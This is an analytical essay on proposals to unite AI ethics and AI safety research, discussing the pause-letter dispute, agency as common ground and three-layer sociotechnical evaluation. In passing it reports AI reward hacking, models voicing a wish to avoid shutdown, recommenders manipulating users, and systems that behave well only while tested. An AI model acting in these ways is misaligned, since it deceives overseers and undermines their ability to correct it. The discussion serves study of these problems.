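# Proposals for Uniting AI Ethics and AI Safety: Agency, Layered Evaluation, Power and Audit

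## The two research communities and what a bridge would have to do

The AI ethics and AI safety research communities both study how artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm and how people can prevent it. AI ethics focuses on fairness, accountability, transparency and the harms of deployed systems. Some authors call it FATE, with the E standing for ethics. AI safety focuses on alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals people intend for it), robustness, dangerous capabilities and catastrophic risk, including human extinction. Members of both communities tend to think that companies build and release AI with too little restraint. Yet they seldom write papers together, they compete for attention and money, and they have argued in public for about a decade over whose problems come first.

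Several researchers have looked for common ground between the two communities. A bridge is a framing or mechanism proposed for this purpose. A framing is an account of the central problem with AI that suggests what to study and fix first. A mechanism is something the two communities could use together, even if they disagree about what that problem is.

### Where the two communities come from

Fear of machines beyond human control is nearly as old as AI research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine clever enough to improve itself and called it the last invention humanity would need, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, recounts how early predictions of human-level AI then failed, most researchers turned to narrow applications,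 and only a minority stayed worried until the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. They also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with available resources and gives high priority to preventing human extinction.

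In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues turned this philosophical concern into an engineering agenda. They asked how to stop a system from causing damage that its objective does not penalize, from earning a high score in ways its designers did not intend (reward hacking), and from taking dangerous actions while it learns. Their other two questions were how people can supervise work they lack the time to check in full, and how a system can cope with conditions unlike those of its training.

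AI ethics has different roots. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces them to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how society and technology shape each other. Researchers typically study systems that already affect people's lives. One much-discussed case is software used to evaluate offenders in the United States, in which investigative journalists reported racial bias in 2016.

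*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, is an example of AI ethics research. It warned that ever-larger language models consume a great deal of energy, absorb prejudice from text on the web, and produce fluent sentences that readers mistake for a sign of understanding. Gebru was co-head of AI ethics at Google at the time, and Fortune (2023) reported that the paper contributed to the company's decision to fire her. As Roytburg and Miller describe it, safety researchers often look for the fault in the objective that developers gave a system, while ethics researchers look for it in the social arrangements that the system reproduces at scale.

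The venues differ too. AI ethics has two main conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, which both date from 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of its newest work appears as preprints and blog posts from laboratories and individual researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. They found injustice, facial recognition and the lack of recourse against automated decisions almost exclusively in the ethics papers, and catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks (hidden triggers planted in a model) almost exclusively in the safety papers. The two groups also used different methods. Ethics researchers involve the people a system affects in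 its design, which safety researchers hardly ever do. Safety researchers produce most of the work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

The two communities can also study the same topic for different purposes. Both want to explain what AI systems do, but an ethics researcher may want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can act on, while a safety researcher wants one that helps engineers monitor and control the model.

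### The 2023 pause letter

The two communities were on bad terms before the news covered their dispute. In a November 2022 talk, which Häggström (2024) recounts, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson admitted that until recently he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

The wider public learned of it through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks. The letter's more than 31,000 signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They warned of propaganda and lost jobs, and also of "nonhuman minds" that might outnumber and replace humanity. They cited *Stochastic Parrots* among their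 supporting research.

Its four authors objected within days. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quoted their reply. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says the harms are already present and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. Mitchell added, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, thought the letter distracted from the regulation and enforcement that people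 needed immediately. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Reuters that short-term and long-term risks both deserved to be taken seriously.

The two sides were closer on remedies than their tone suggests. The signatories wanted outside audits, liability for harm, new regulators and watermarking. The critics who wrote *Stochastic Parrots* wanted regulation for transparency and accountability, and an end to exploitative labour practices. The two sides disagreed about the problem, with the signatories writing about what powerful machines might do and the critics about what companies were doing.

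The dispute also made the two camps look more clearly divided than they are. In June 2023, a few weeks after prominent researchers and chief executives signed a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI, VentureBeat reported a counter-statement from the ethics side. In it, FAccT's executive committee said that research had long anticipated the harms of AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability" and that tools to address them already existed. More than 250 people signed it, including Gebru and the auditing researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji, but also David Krueger, Roman Yampolskiy and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who are better known for work on AI safety.

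Bristow and colleagues treat the two camps as stereotypes that matter because people act on them. They argue that both names mislead, since concern for future generations is itself an ethical position, and someone the police stop because of a biased algorithm has a safety problem. Many people fit neither description, including open-source developers, security professionals and the "accelerationists" who want AI to advance faster. Others hold positions from both camps. Press coverage has begun to reflect this variety. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) presents a range of competing voices and ideologies, whereas reporters used to describe two sides.

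Still, Bristow and colleagues think the difference is real. They trace much of it to one factual question, how likely it is that people will build autonomous systems they cannot control. Most safety researchers expect this to become possible eventually, while most ethics researchers put the probability close to zero for the foreseeable future. Their values also differ. Safety researchers lean utilitarian and count the interests of as many people as possible, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. A person could change their mind on the factual question and keep their values, so new evidence about AI capabilities would narrow the disagreement without ending it.

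### Reconciling the near term with the long term

Before 2023, most people trying to reconcile the two communities described the split as one between present and future concerns. Baum called the two sides presentists, who wanted attention for existing AI, and futurists, who wanted it for future, radically transformative AI. He noticed an irony in the futurist position. The principle that all lives count equally is a reason to oppose racial bias, but extending it to the vast number of people not yet born makes racial bias today seem minor.

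Baum proposed replacing the old division with one between "intellectualists", who develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who develop it for the benefit of society. Societalists could come from either of the old factions and work together on the norms of the AI profession, on techniques that make any AI system more beneficial, and on policy. Baum deliberately looked for activities that "require no compromise or other sacrifice". This makes the proposal attractive but also limits it. Nearly everyone in AI ethics and AI safety is already a societalist, so the realignment would put them in one faction without settling their disputes over which impacts matter most. Baum regarded such disputes as normal politics. His presentists were also a mixed group, including the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars, and many engineers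 with no particular interest in justice.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, proposed something closer to a trade. They argued that people who worry about the long term should care about today's policies and research directions, because these could shape what comes later. People who work on privacy or bias could use the long-term group's forecasting and contingency planning. Each group's existing agenda gives it a reason to read the other's work, so neither has to change its priorities.

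Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, doubted the vocabulary itself. They found that "near-term" and "long-term" ran together four separate matters:

- how advanced the AI systems in question are;
- how far into the future their impacts reach;
- how certain and well understood those impacts are;
- how extreme they are.

Each is a matter of degree, and a research topic can be low on one and high on another. Present-day algorithms might entrench inequality for generations, so a researcher who studies this works on both current technology and distant effects. The binary hides such work, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that people had neglected it as a result. The binary had also led researchers to argue at cross purposes. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did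 not depend on its arriving soon.

Bristow and colleagues later added that bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, and that failures of control may do serious harm within a decade. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the pause letter also cited, told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to worsen the risk of nuclear war or climate catastrophe, a view that is hard to place on any timeline. The dispute in 2023 was over what causes a harm and who should answer for it, and knowing when a harm will occur settles neither question. The tension between present harms and long-term risks remains, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that the divide between the two communities is often a proxy for it. But they ask how the communities could place present bias and future loss of control on one continuum of unequal power and shrinking human agency, instead of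 treating them as rival priorities.

### Ways of engaging and senses of bridging

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify relations between the two communities by engagement, which is how directly a researcher takes up the other community's positions, and integration, which is how far the researcher brings together the concerns or methods of both. Each can be high or low, which gives four modes.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What it can offer | What it risks |
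|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Brings out whose evidence and authority count | Personal attacks and entrenched positions |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Time for concrete work, away from divisive debates | Caricatures that nobody corrects |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | Broad coalitions with a united front towards regulators | Neglect of problems that lie between the fields |
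| Critical bridging | High | High | Joint work that keeps real disagreements in view | A false consensus that dilutes governance |

The scheme is useful, with two reservations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but when they classify papers, they also count those that simply don't mention the other field. A technical paper on noisy data that never mentions AI ethics may not be refusing anything, which matters for their finding that 95.4 per cent of the papers are disengaged. The scheme also rates compartmentalised coexistence high on integration, although they describe it as appearing unified without much integration. They have in mind something like a conference with one session on fairness and another on alignment, where the speakers never respond to each other.

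They favour critical bridging and distinguish three meanings of it. Bridging communities means building institutional and social links, such as joint doctoral programmes or common standards of peer review. Bridging worldviews means reconciling the moral and political values behind each agenda. Bridging problems means finding research questions that need both kinds of expertise. For example, they cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models can bias the models' predictions against marginalised groups. Neither community can settle alone whether reducing toxic speech justifies that bias.

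Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh defend bridging only the problems, not the communities. A merger may be unworkable because the communities have different funders and priorities. It could also be undesirable, since separate lines of inquiry can catch errors that a forced synthesis would miss. This is conjecture, as they did no fieldwork on either community and leave the question to sociologists and anthropologists. But the reasoning is plausible, because two people can work on the toxic-speech problem even if one considers human extinction a serious prospect and the other a fantasy. They also expect common problems to draw the communities closer over time, but their data cannot test this.

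Bristow and colleagues are more optimistic about worldviews. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, which people share in outline, and a conception, a detailed interpretation of it. Someone could accept the concept of AI safety and reject the conception that some of its founders held, with its ideas about the place of superhuman AI in human history. But some critics resist the idea of a bridge. Bender, in a post that OODA Loop excerpted, objected to the word "schism" because it implies that something once whole broke apart. Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that some critics reject the search for value on "both sides" altogether, but believe, without survey evidence, that these critics are a minority.

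### What to ask of a bridge

These earlier efforts suggest what a new proposal has to answer:

- What is the problem that the two communities are supposed to share?
- Which harms does the proposal cover, and which does it leave out?
- What would count as acceptance by each community?
- What would each have to concede, in priorities and in resources?

A framing has been accepted as a bridge only if both communities use it, and passing mentions are weak evidence of that. In the scoring that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use, citing the other field in passing earns two points out of four for engagement, which still counts as low. It is better evidence if researchers from the community that did not devise the framing use it to choose their problems, or if a conference or funder changes what it selects because of it.

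A community that accepts a bridge must make concessions, which means ranking some things lower, sharing them or no longer insisting on them. Some concessions concern what researchers say. According to Bristow and colleagues, some ethics researchers want safety researchers to admit that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. Safety researchers want ethics researchers to stop dismissing catastrophic risk without an argument. Other concessions would change the work. Roytburg and Miller report engineers' complaint that calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to translate into changes to a model or its training. To address this, ethics researchers would have to specify the changes they want in more detail, or safety researchers would have to accept remedies outside the model. Money and staff time are harder still to concede, because the charge that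 catastrophic risk distracts from present harm is largely about who gets them.

The two communities would need to agree on more to share a method than to share a procedure. An audit is a shared procedure in which someone able to report failure checks a system or organisation against stated criteria, and it requires little agreement about why AI is dangerous. *Bridging the gap* (Maas and Stix, 2021) recommended arrangements of this kind for AI policy, calling them incompletely theorised agreements, in which people agree on a practice while they disagree about the principles that justify it. Sharing a method requires researchers to accept one another's evidence. Layered evaluation, for example, assesses the model, people's interaction with it and its effects on society, so each community has to take seriously some measurements it did not design.

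Proposing a shared cause is the most demanding way to connect the two communities, because both must believe that one mechanism lies behind harms they have so far explained separately. If that belief is wrong for either set of harms, the proposal mostly fails. Two proposals take this approach. The first identifies the cause as power concentration, in which a few firms, states or people gain decisive control over AI, or through AI over others. The second identifies it as the agency of AI systems, the degree to which a system pursues goals over time without detailed instructions or human mediation.

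## Agency as common ground

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) proposes uniting the two communities around agency. The paper was presented at FAccT in June 2023, less than three months after the pause letter, and addressed to ethics researchers, but part of the impetus came from AI safety. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2023), which works on AI safety, announced that the 22 authors included one of its researchers and three of its former interns. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, lists bridging AI safety and AI ethics among the lead author's interests in its profile *Alan Chan*. In the Future of Life Institute's profile, also titled *Alan Chan*, he says he cares about existential risk because a misaligned being of superior intelligence would probably outcompete humans. The paper's premises do not require readers to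 share that view.

Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to counter the assumption that developers fully control what their systems do. That assumption suits machine learning less well than it suits a program in which a person wrote every step, because developers set an objective and a training procedure, and the trained system may meet the objective in a way nobody foresaw. This can happen even without a programming mistake, so Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from bugs.

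### Four characteristics

They give no test for whether a system is an agent. Instead they name four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can accomplish a goal that people give it without concrete instructions on how to do so.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
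- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if its developers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its developers designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types queries, opens the results, reads the papers, follows up their bibliographies and writes a summary. A more agentic system would do all of this given only the topic. The user would no longer have to specify which papers were relevant, but would also lose the ability to do so.

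Chan and colleagues do not consider a factory robot to have agency, even if it runs for a long time without an operator, because it acts only within the factory and affects only the product it makes. They also set aside consciousness and moral agency. They base their account on the principal-agent relationship in economics, in which one party delegates a task, without specifying how to do it, to another party with different information and incentives.

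The scheme has no weights, so it cannot rank a system that plans further ahead against one that acts more directly on the world. Chan and colleagues suggest that others develop metrics, partly so that researchers can study when agency causes harm rather than merely accompanying it.

### The argument and its likely opponents

As a bridge between the communities, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

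1. Developers are building and deploying increasingly agentic systems, and have strong incentives to continue.
2. Greater agency brings harms that are delayed, spread through society, or take decisions out of people's hands.
3. These harms extend concerns that AI ethics already has.
4. Both communities should therefore anticipate them, before the systems are in wide use.

For the second premise, Chan and colleagues begin with harms that build up from decisions too small to alarm anyone. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm contributed to higher rents across the United States. They also discuss recommender systems that companies train by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error to maximise a reward. If the reward is a user's engagement over months, the system has an incentive to change the user's tastes or beliefs, because a more predictable user is easier to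 engage.

A second class of harm is collective disempowerment. A government might hand tax policy to an AI system, or many organisations might each delegate a little more until people no longer control important functions of society. Even if the decisions were good, citizens might not be able to learn the reasons for them. Chan and colleagues follow the philosopher Seth Lazar in holding that political authority is not legitimate without such reasons. Power could also concentrate among the people who build and run the systems.

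The last class contains harms that nobody has identified yet, and here Chan and colleagues rely on AI safety research. In the video game CoastRunners, a system trained to maximise its score drove in circles and never finished the race. Such reward hacking could do serious damage in finance or health care. Chan and colleagues also cite a finding that language models with more reinforcement learning more often express a wish to gain wealth or avoid shutdown, but they caution that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

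The evidence that agency itself causes these harms is uneven. The recommender case is the most convincing, because the incentive to manipulate users comes from the reward's long horizon. The evidence on reward hacking is harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues report that reward hacking can increase abruptly with a model's size or training time, but a larger model is more capable in many ways, and agency is only one of them.

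Ethics and safety researchers have reason to resist different premises. Chan and colleagues answer objections that an ethics researcher would raise, mostly to the forecast in the first premise and to the word "agency". For an ethics researcher, accepting the argument would mean spending time on systems that do not yet affect many people. Safety researchers already do this, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the safety approach as anticipatory, in contrast to the concern with injustice and tangible harms in AI ethics. Safety researchers would more likely resist the third premise, which treats rising rents and loss of control as related problems. Roytburg and Miller observe that safety researchers frame alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers frame it as one of justice. A safety researcher who accepted the third premise would have to treat questions of justice as part of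 the problem and rely partly on the audits and documentation methods that ethics researchers developed.

### How the forecast has fared

Chan and colleagues predicted that larger models and more data would produce appreciably more agentic systems even without a major breakthrough. In 2023 the evidence for this came mostly from research and from systems the public never saw, such as those controlling the cooling of Google's data centres. Consumer products like AutoGPT, which chained together calls to GPT-4 to carry out a task on a user's computer, had only just appeared.

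Developers have since gone well beyond that. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, selected by criteria drawn partly from Chan and colleagues. Of these, 24 were released or given major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. Agents that operate a web browser had the most autonomy, with users only approving actions or watching.

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison close to the literature-review example. It uses Perplexity's own data to compare sessions that began with nearly identical requests in the company's AI search product and its agent, Computer. The search product worked for 33 seconds per session without the user, and the agent worked for 26 minutes. People also delegate larger tasks than before. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026,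 about a quarter of a sample of individual users of its agent, Codex, had given it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. A language model estimated how long the tasks would take a person, and OpenAI calls these estimates directional.

Typical use is less dramatic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest stretches of unaided work by Claude Code, the company's programming agent, nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, but the median stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. Among actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 73 per cent appeared to involve a human in some way and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible.

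However, human involvement can mean little. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the authors did. The developers settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passed tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. A person who checks only the test results is formally in the loop, but mediates much less of the system's impact than someone who reads the code.

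Chan and colleagues expected the objection that AI systems often do not work, which might discourage companies from deploying more agentic ones. Raji and colleagues had documented deployed systems that broke under ordinary conditions, or that companies had sold for impossible tasks such as inferring criminality from a face. Chan and colleagues replied that failure does little to curb hype and investment, and that companies had repeatedly deployed systems that then failed, often at the expense of marginalised groups.

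The reply has held up well, except in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability, and that companies were deploying agents anyway. But unreliability does affect how much freedom people give an agent. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, a 2026 evaluation of leading models, cites a survey of 306 practitioners in which 68 per cent of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. In health care, *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) describes a widening gap between the increasingly autonomous systems that vendors advertise and the tightly constrained assistants that hospitals run. Rules based on the vendors'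 claims would govern systems that no hospital was using, so the forecast needs a separate check in each sector.

A further objection is that anticipating agentic AI is technological determinism. If researchers treat its arrival as certain, they relieve its developers of responsibility and weaken the case for stopping them. Chan and colleagues answer that a person can campaign to ban some uses of agentic systems while studying how to reduce the harm if the campaign fails. The two activities are consistent, but Chan and colleagues admit that such research can make agentic AI seem more inevitable, and the only remedy they offer is careful wording.

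Chan and colleagues give five reasons for expecting more agency, and four are social: profit, military advantage, scientific prestige and the absence of regulation. People can change all four. The fifth is that agency may emerge unplanned as models improve. Anthropic's data also support the social explanation, because the length of the longest unaided runs grew smoothly and did not jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that its models could already work with more autonomy than people allow them. Chan and colleagues propose that regulators could set a threshold of agency and forbid systems above it in sectors such as energy, finance and criminal justice.

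### Responsibility and hidden labour

Many ethics researchers object to the word "agency" because a company could blame the agent for what the company did. Chan and colleagues reply that agency and responsibility are separate. The people who build or deploy a system are responsible for what it does, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They add that holding individuals accountable is not enough, since economic incentives and company culture also shape what developers do.

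The moral claim is sound, but in practice the analogy works only if someone can find the employer. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source agent, after an incident in which the only identifiable actor was the agent, not its operator. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes more generally that under current designs nobody can clearly attribute responsibility for what agents do, or enforce it. Staufer and colleagues found that even with commercial products, one company may supply the model, another the software around it and a third the setting, so no single party is clearly responsible.

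Describing AI as having human-like agency may add to the problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that if legislators adopt this language, they could shift responsibility away from the organisations that design and deploy AI. That is a reason to draft laws carefully, but the OpenClaw operator escaped blame by being anonymous, and a different word for the software would not have identified the operator. Chan and colleagues were right to separate the two concepts, but their reply needs rules that tie every agent to a person or company.

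Some critics go further and call AI agency a myth that hides the people who designed the system and the often exploited workers who labelled its data. Chan and colleagues agree about the hidden labour but argue against dismissing machine agency, because people who rule it out from the start will not notice when they are giving up their own agency.

This works because they define agency by what a system does. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) asks whether "agent" is just a convenient metaphor that suits interface designers and marketing departments. Even if it is, Perplexity's product still works for 26 minutes without its user. But the definition only establishes that software can run unattended, which many of the critics never denied. They objected to what the word leads people to overlook, and a researcher could study all four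 characteristics without considering the workers.

### Harms that agency does not explain

A court may use a risk score to decide who stays in jail before trial. The software calculates the score from a fixed set of facts, and a judge decides what to do with it. The software does not plan or act directly on the world, so it would be hard to make it less agentic. If the score is biased, the cause lies in the records it is based on and in the court's decision to use it. Exploitative data labelling is an even clearer case of harm that does not come from a system's agency, because it occurs before there is a finished system that could act.

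Chan and colleagues concede part of this. They note that many of the delayed harms people attribute to social media do not involve algorithms trained to act over long time horizons. They also call their work a continuation of research on automated decisions, which suggests they mean to add to the AI ethics agenda, not replace it. But a framing that adds a topic does less to unite the two communities than one that explains what they already study.

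It also leaves out some of AI safety's concerns. Staufer and colleagues point out that a chatbot can do harm when a person acts on its output, for example by running malicious code it wrote. The person supplies the goal and takes the action, so the danger comes from the model's capabilities and depends little on its agency.

Chan and colleagues often cite power as a reason for ethics researchers to care about agentic systems. They borrow the term "coding elite" for the developers, executives, investors and professors who control the algorithms behind much of modern life. More agentic systems would let this elite extend its control to tasks that software cannot yet perform, such as running a business, and large industrial laboratories would probably profit most because they can afford the largest models. The market has developed in this direction, since nearly all the agents in the 2025 index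 depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An ethics researcher could accept all of this and still decide to study the companies, treating agency as one of several ways they gain control.

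## Evaluation in three layers

Researchers can share a method for testing AI systems without agreeing on what makes them dangerous. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), a team of 13 at Google DeepMind, proposed such a method in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, four months after Chan and colleagues presented their paper on agency. They argue that testing a model alone cannot show whether it is safe, because the same output may be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. They therefore divide evaluation into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact.

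Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a similar case in "AI safety on whose terms?", published in *Science* in July 2023. Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* summarises the article as an argument against a narrow technical approach. He and Nelson wanted more work that places the risks of an AI system within the larger social systems it belongs to. According to a line quoted in Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026), they thought only this broader approach could limit both the current and the potential dangers of advanced AI. Weidinger and colleagues cite the article when they describe the gap they want to close: evaluators who look only at data, model architecture and other components miss the human and social factors that help determine whether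 harm occurs.

### The debt to safety engineering

The central idea comes from system safety, a school of engineering associated with Nancy Leveson. Older methods were developed in industries that handled hazardous materials under tightly controlled conditions. Engineers assessed how each component or step could fail and treated the sum of these assessments as an assessment of the whole. Leveson argued that this does not work for complex systems in which software and people interact quite freely, because danger can arise from the interaction itself. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies Leveson's work to AI, adds that people will always make some bad decisions, but that these cause accidents only when the system's structure allows it.

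Both communities have some claim to this tradition. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* points out that safety engineers have long used sociotechnical methods. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 AI safety papers from before November 2023 and concluded that the field extends established safety engineering. But the largest group of those papers dealt with noise and outliers in data. Such papers mostly examine whether a component works reliably, an approach Leveson found insufficient. Safety researchers who recognise their field's engineering heritage may therefore still have to change what they test.

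### What each layer covers

At the capability layer, evaluators examine the AI system and its technical parts, including its outputs, training data and filters, and the energy it uses to produce an answer. They run the system on fixed sets of tasks (benchmarks), try to provoke it into harmful behaviour (adversarial testing, or red teaming), or ask people to judge its outputs against set criteria. Developers can easily repeat benchmarks throughout training, but a benchmark may not measure the harm it is meant to measure. In one test for harmful stereotypes, some of the word pairs were harmless, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon". Even with a sound test, evaluators cannot tell who will use a capability or for what purpose.

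The human interaction layer always requires human participants. Evaluators run behavioural experiments, study how people use a particular product, or monitor its use after release. They want to know whether the system works for the people who rely on it, whether it works worse for some groups, and whether it has side effects such as misplaced trust. An experiment can isolate a cause but may not resemble ordinary use, and monitoring has the opposite weakness. A small experiment can also miss an effect that is slight for each user but serious across millions.

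At the systemic impact layer, evaluators study the society, economy or natural environment that the system enters. The setting can be as large as a national labour market or as small as one clinic. Evaluators can release the system in stages, carry out impact assessments before or after deployment, or forecast and simulate its effects. Some effects appear only at this layer. For example, if everyone consults the same few models, people's writing and ideas may become more alike, even though no single conversation does any harm. It is hard to attribute such a change to an AI system when much else is changing too. Pilot studies can also mislead, because an effect in one workplace may disappear once every competitor has the same tool.

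Each layer adds context to the one before, but evaluators do not have to work through them in order. Before a system is finished, they can inspect its training data, study why people believe false statements, and examine how comparable technologies affected the economy. Society also influences the system, for instance when data labelers' opinions shape what it learns.

Later authors have not always kept to this. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, use the three layers to describe the history of language technology. In their account, researchers evaluated capability before the 1990s, then human interaction, and, since the launch of ChatGPT, systemic impact. This may be a fair history, but a developer who followed the same order would leave systemic impact until last.

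### Misinformation at each layer

Weidinger and colleagues work through one risk in detail. In May 2023 an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon led several news outlets to report the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell.

An evaluator at the capability layer needs to measure something narrower than "misinformation", such as factuality. The evaluator can check a system's statements against Wikipedia, or use TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit falsehoods that systems learn from human writing. But false content does not always mislead. Hardly anyone would believe a video of a cat scuba diving, for example. So the evaluator must also estimate how credible an output is, and whether it concerns something of public importance, such as an election. Automated realism scores are a poor guide to credibility because they often differ from human judgement.

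Evaluation at the interaction layer examines whether the output deceives people. Experimenters can ask participants to tell synthetic content from real, or measure whether their political views change after they read it. They can also test remedies such as labels. Psychologists have found that labelling some content as false can make people more inclined to believe unlabelled content. A developer who checked only that the labels appeared in the right places would not discover this.

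At the systemic layer, researchers can track public trust in the media over several years or estimate how much synthetic content is in circulation. They can also compare locations with different levels of access to a generative AI system. One group did this using activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, to learn whether such systems reduce what people contribute to public knowledge.

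Results can differ between layers. A system that rarely states falsehoods might still damage public trust if it generates realistic images, because people who know convincing fakes exist can dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

### Dangerous information at each layer

Ethics researchers would find most of the misinformation example familiar. Testing whether the scheme also serves AI safety requires an example of a catastrophic risk. Weidinger and colleagues briefly sketch one about information that could help someone create a biological hazard.

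At the capability layer, testers check whether the system will produce harmful biological information. At the interaction layer, they estimate how likely someone using the system as a laboratory assistant is to assemble something dangerous by accident. They also measure how hard it is for someone with bad intentions to use the system's answers. At the systemic layer, they model how a new biohazard might spread.

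The interaction layer probably contributes most here. A model may recite facts about a pathogen that a novice cannot use, or supply the one step that an expert was missing, and a capability test may not distinguish the two. Uplift studies address this problem through randomised trials that measure how much an AI system increases what people can do. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) described them as many researchers' preferred way of studying people. An uplift study on pathogens evaluates a catastrophic risk at the interaction layer, using an experimental design familiar to psychologists.

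Loss of control fits less well. Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy of harms includes an area for systems that compromise human agency or circumvent meaningful human control. But the risks listed there are the use of someone's likeness without consent, manipulation, overreliance, and the misappropriation of people's work. None of these involves a system that pursues a goal against the wishes of the people running it.

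An evaluator could add that risk by testing whether a system deceives its operators, whether human supervisors notice, and whether organisations that depend on the system could still switch it off. But if the system recognised a test and behaved well until it was over, the capability results would be untrustworthy, even if the test was well designed. Weidinger and colleagues discuss flawed tests at length, but their remedies, such as better documentation and comparison between tests, assume that the system is not working against the evaluator.

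They say their approach accommodates the risks that concern both communities, and that it "can thus serve to coordinate work between these communities". The first claim holds for misuse and, with some additions, for loss of control. The second is weaker, because a researcher studying misinformation and another studying pathogens could each complete all three layers without reading the other's results. Joint work seems most likely at the interaction layer, where both need people who can recruit participants, design experiments and interpret behaviour.

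### What evaluators have measured

Weidinger and colleagues also collected the evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and 75 per cent covered text. They found four evaluations of audio and none of video. Representation harms such as stereotyping were addressed by 83 evaluations, but their range was narrow. Sixty covered only text, 17 per cent concerned associations between binary gender and occupation, and characteristics such as age, disability, religion and social class were largely untested. The survey may therefore be incomplete, and it describes the field as it was three years ago.

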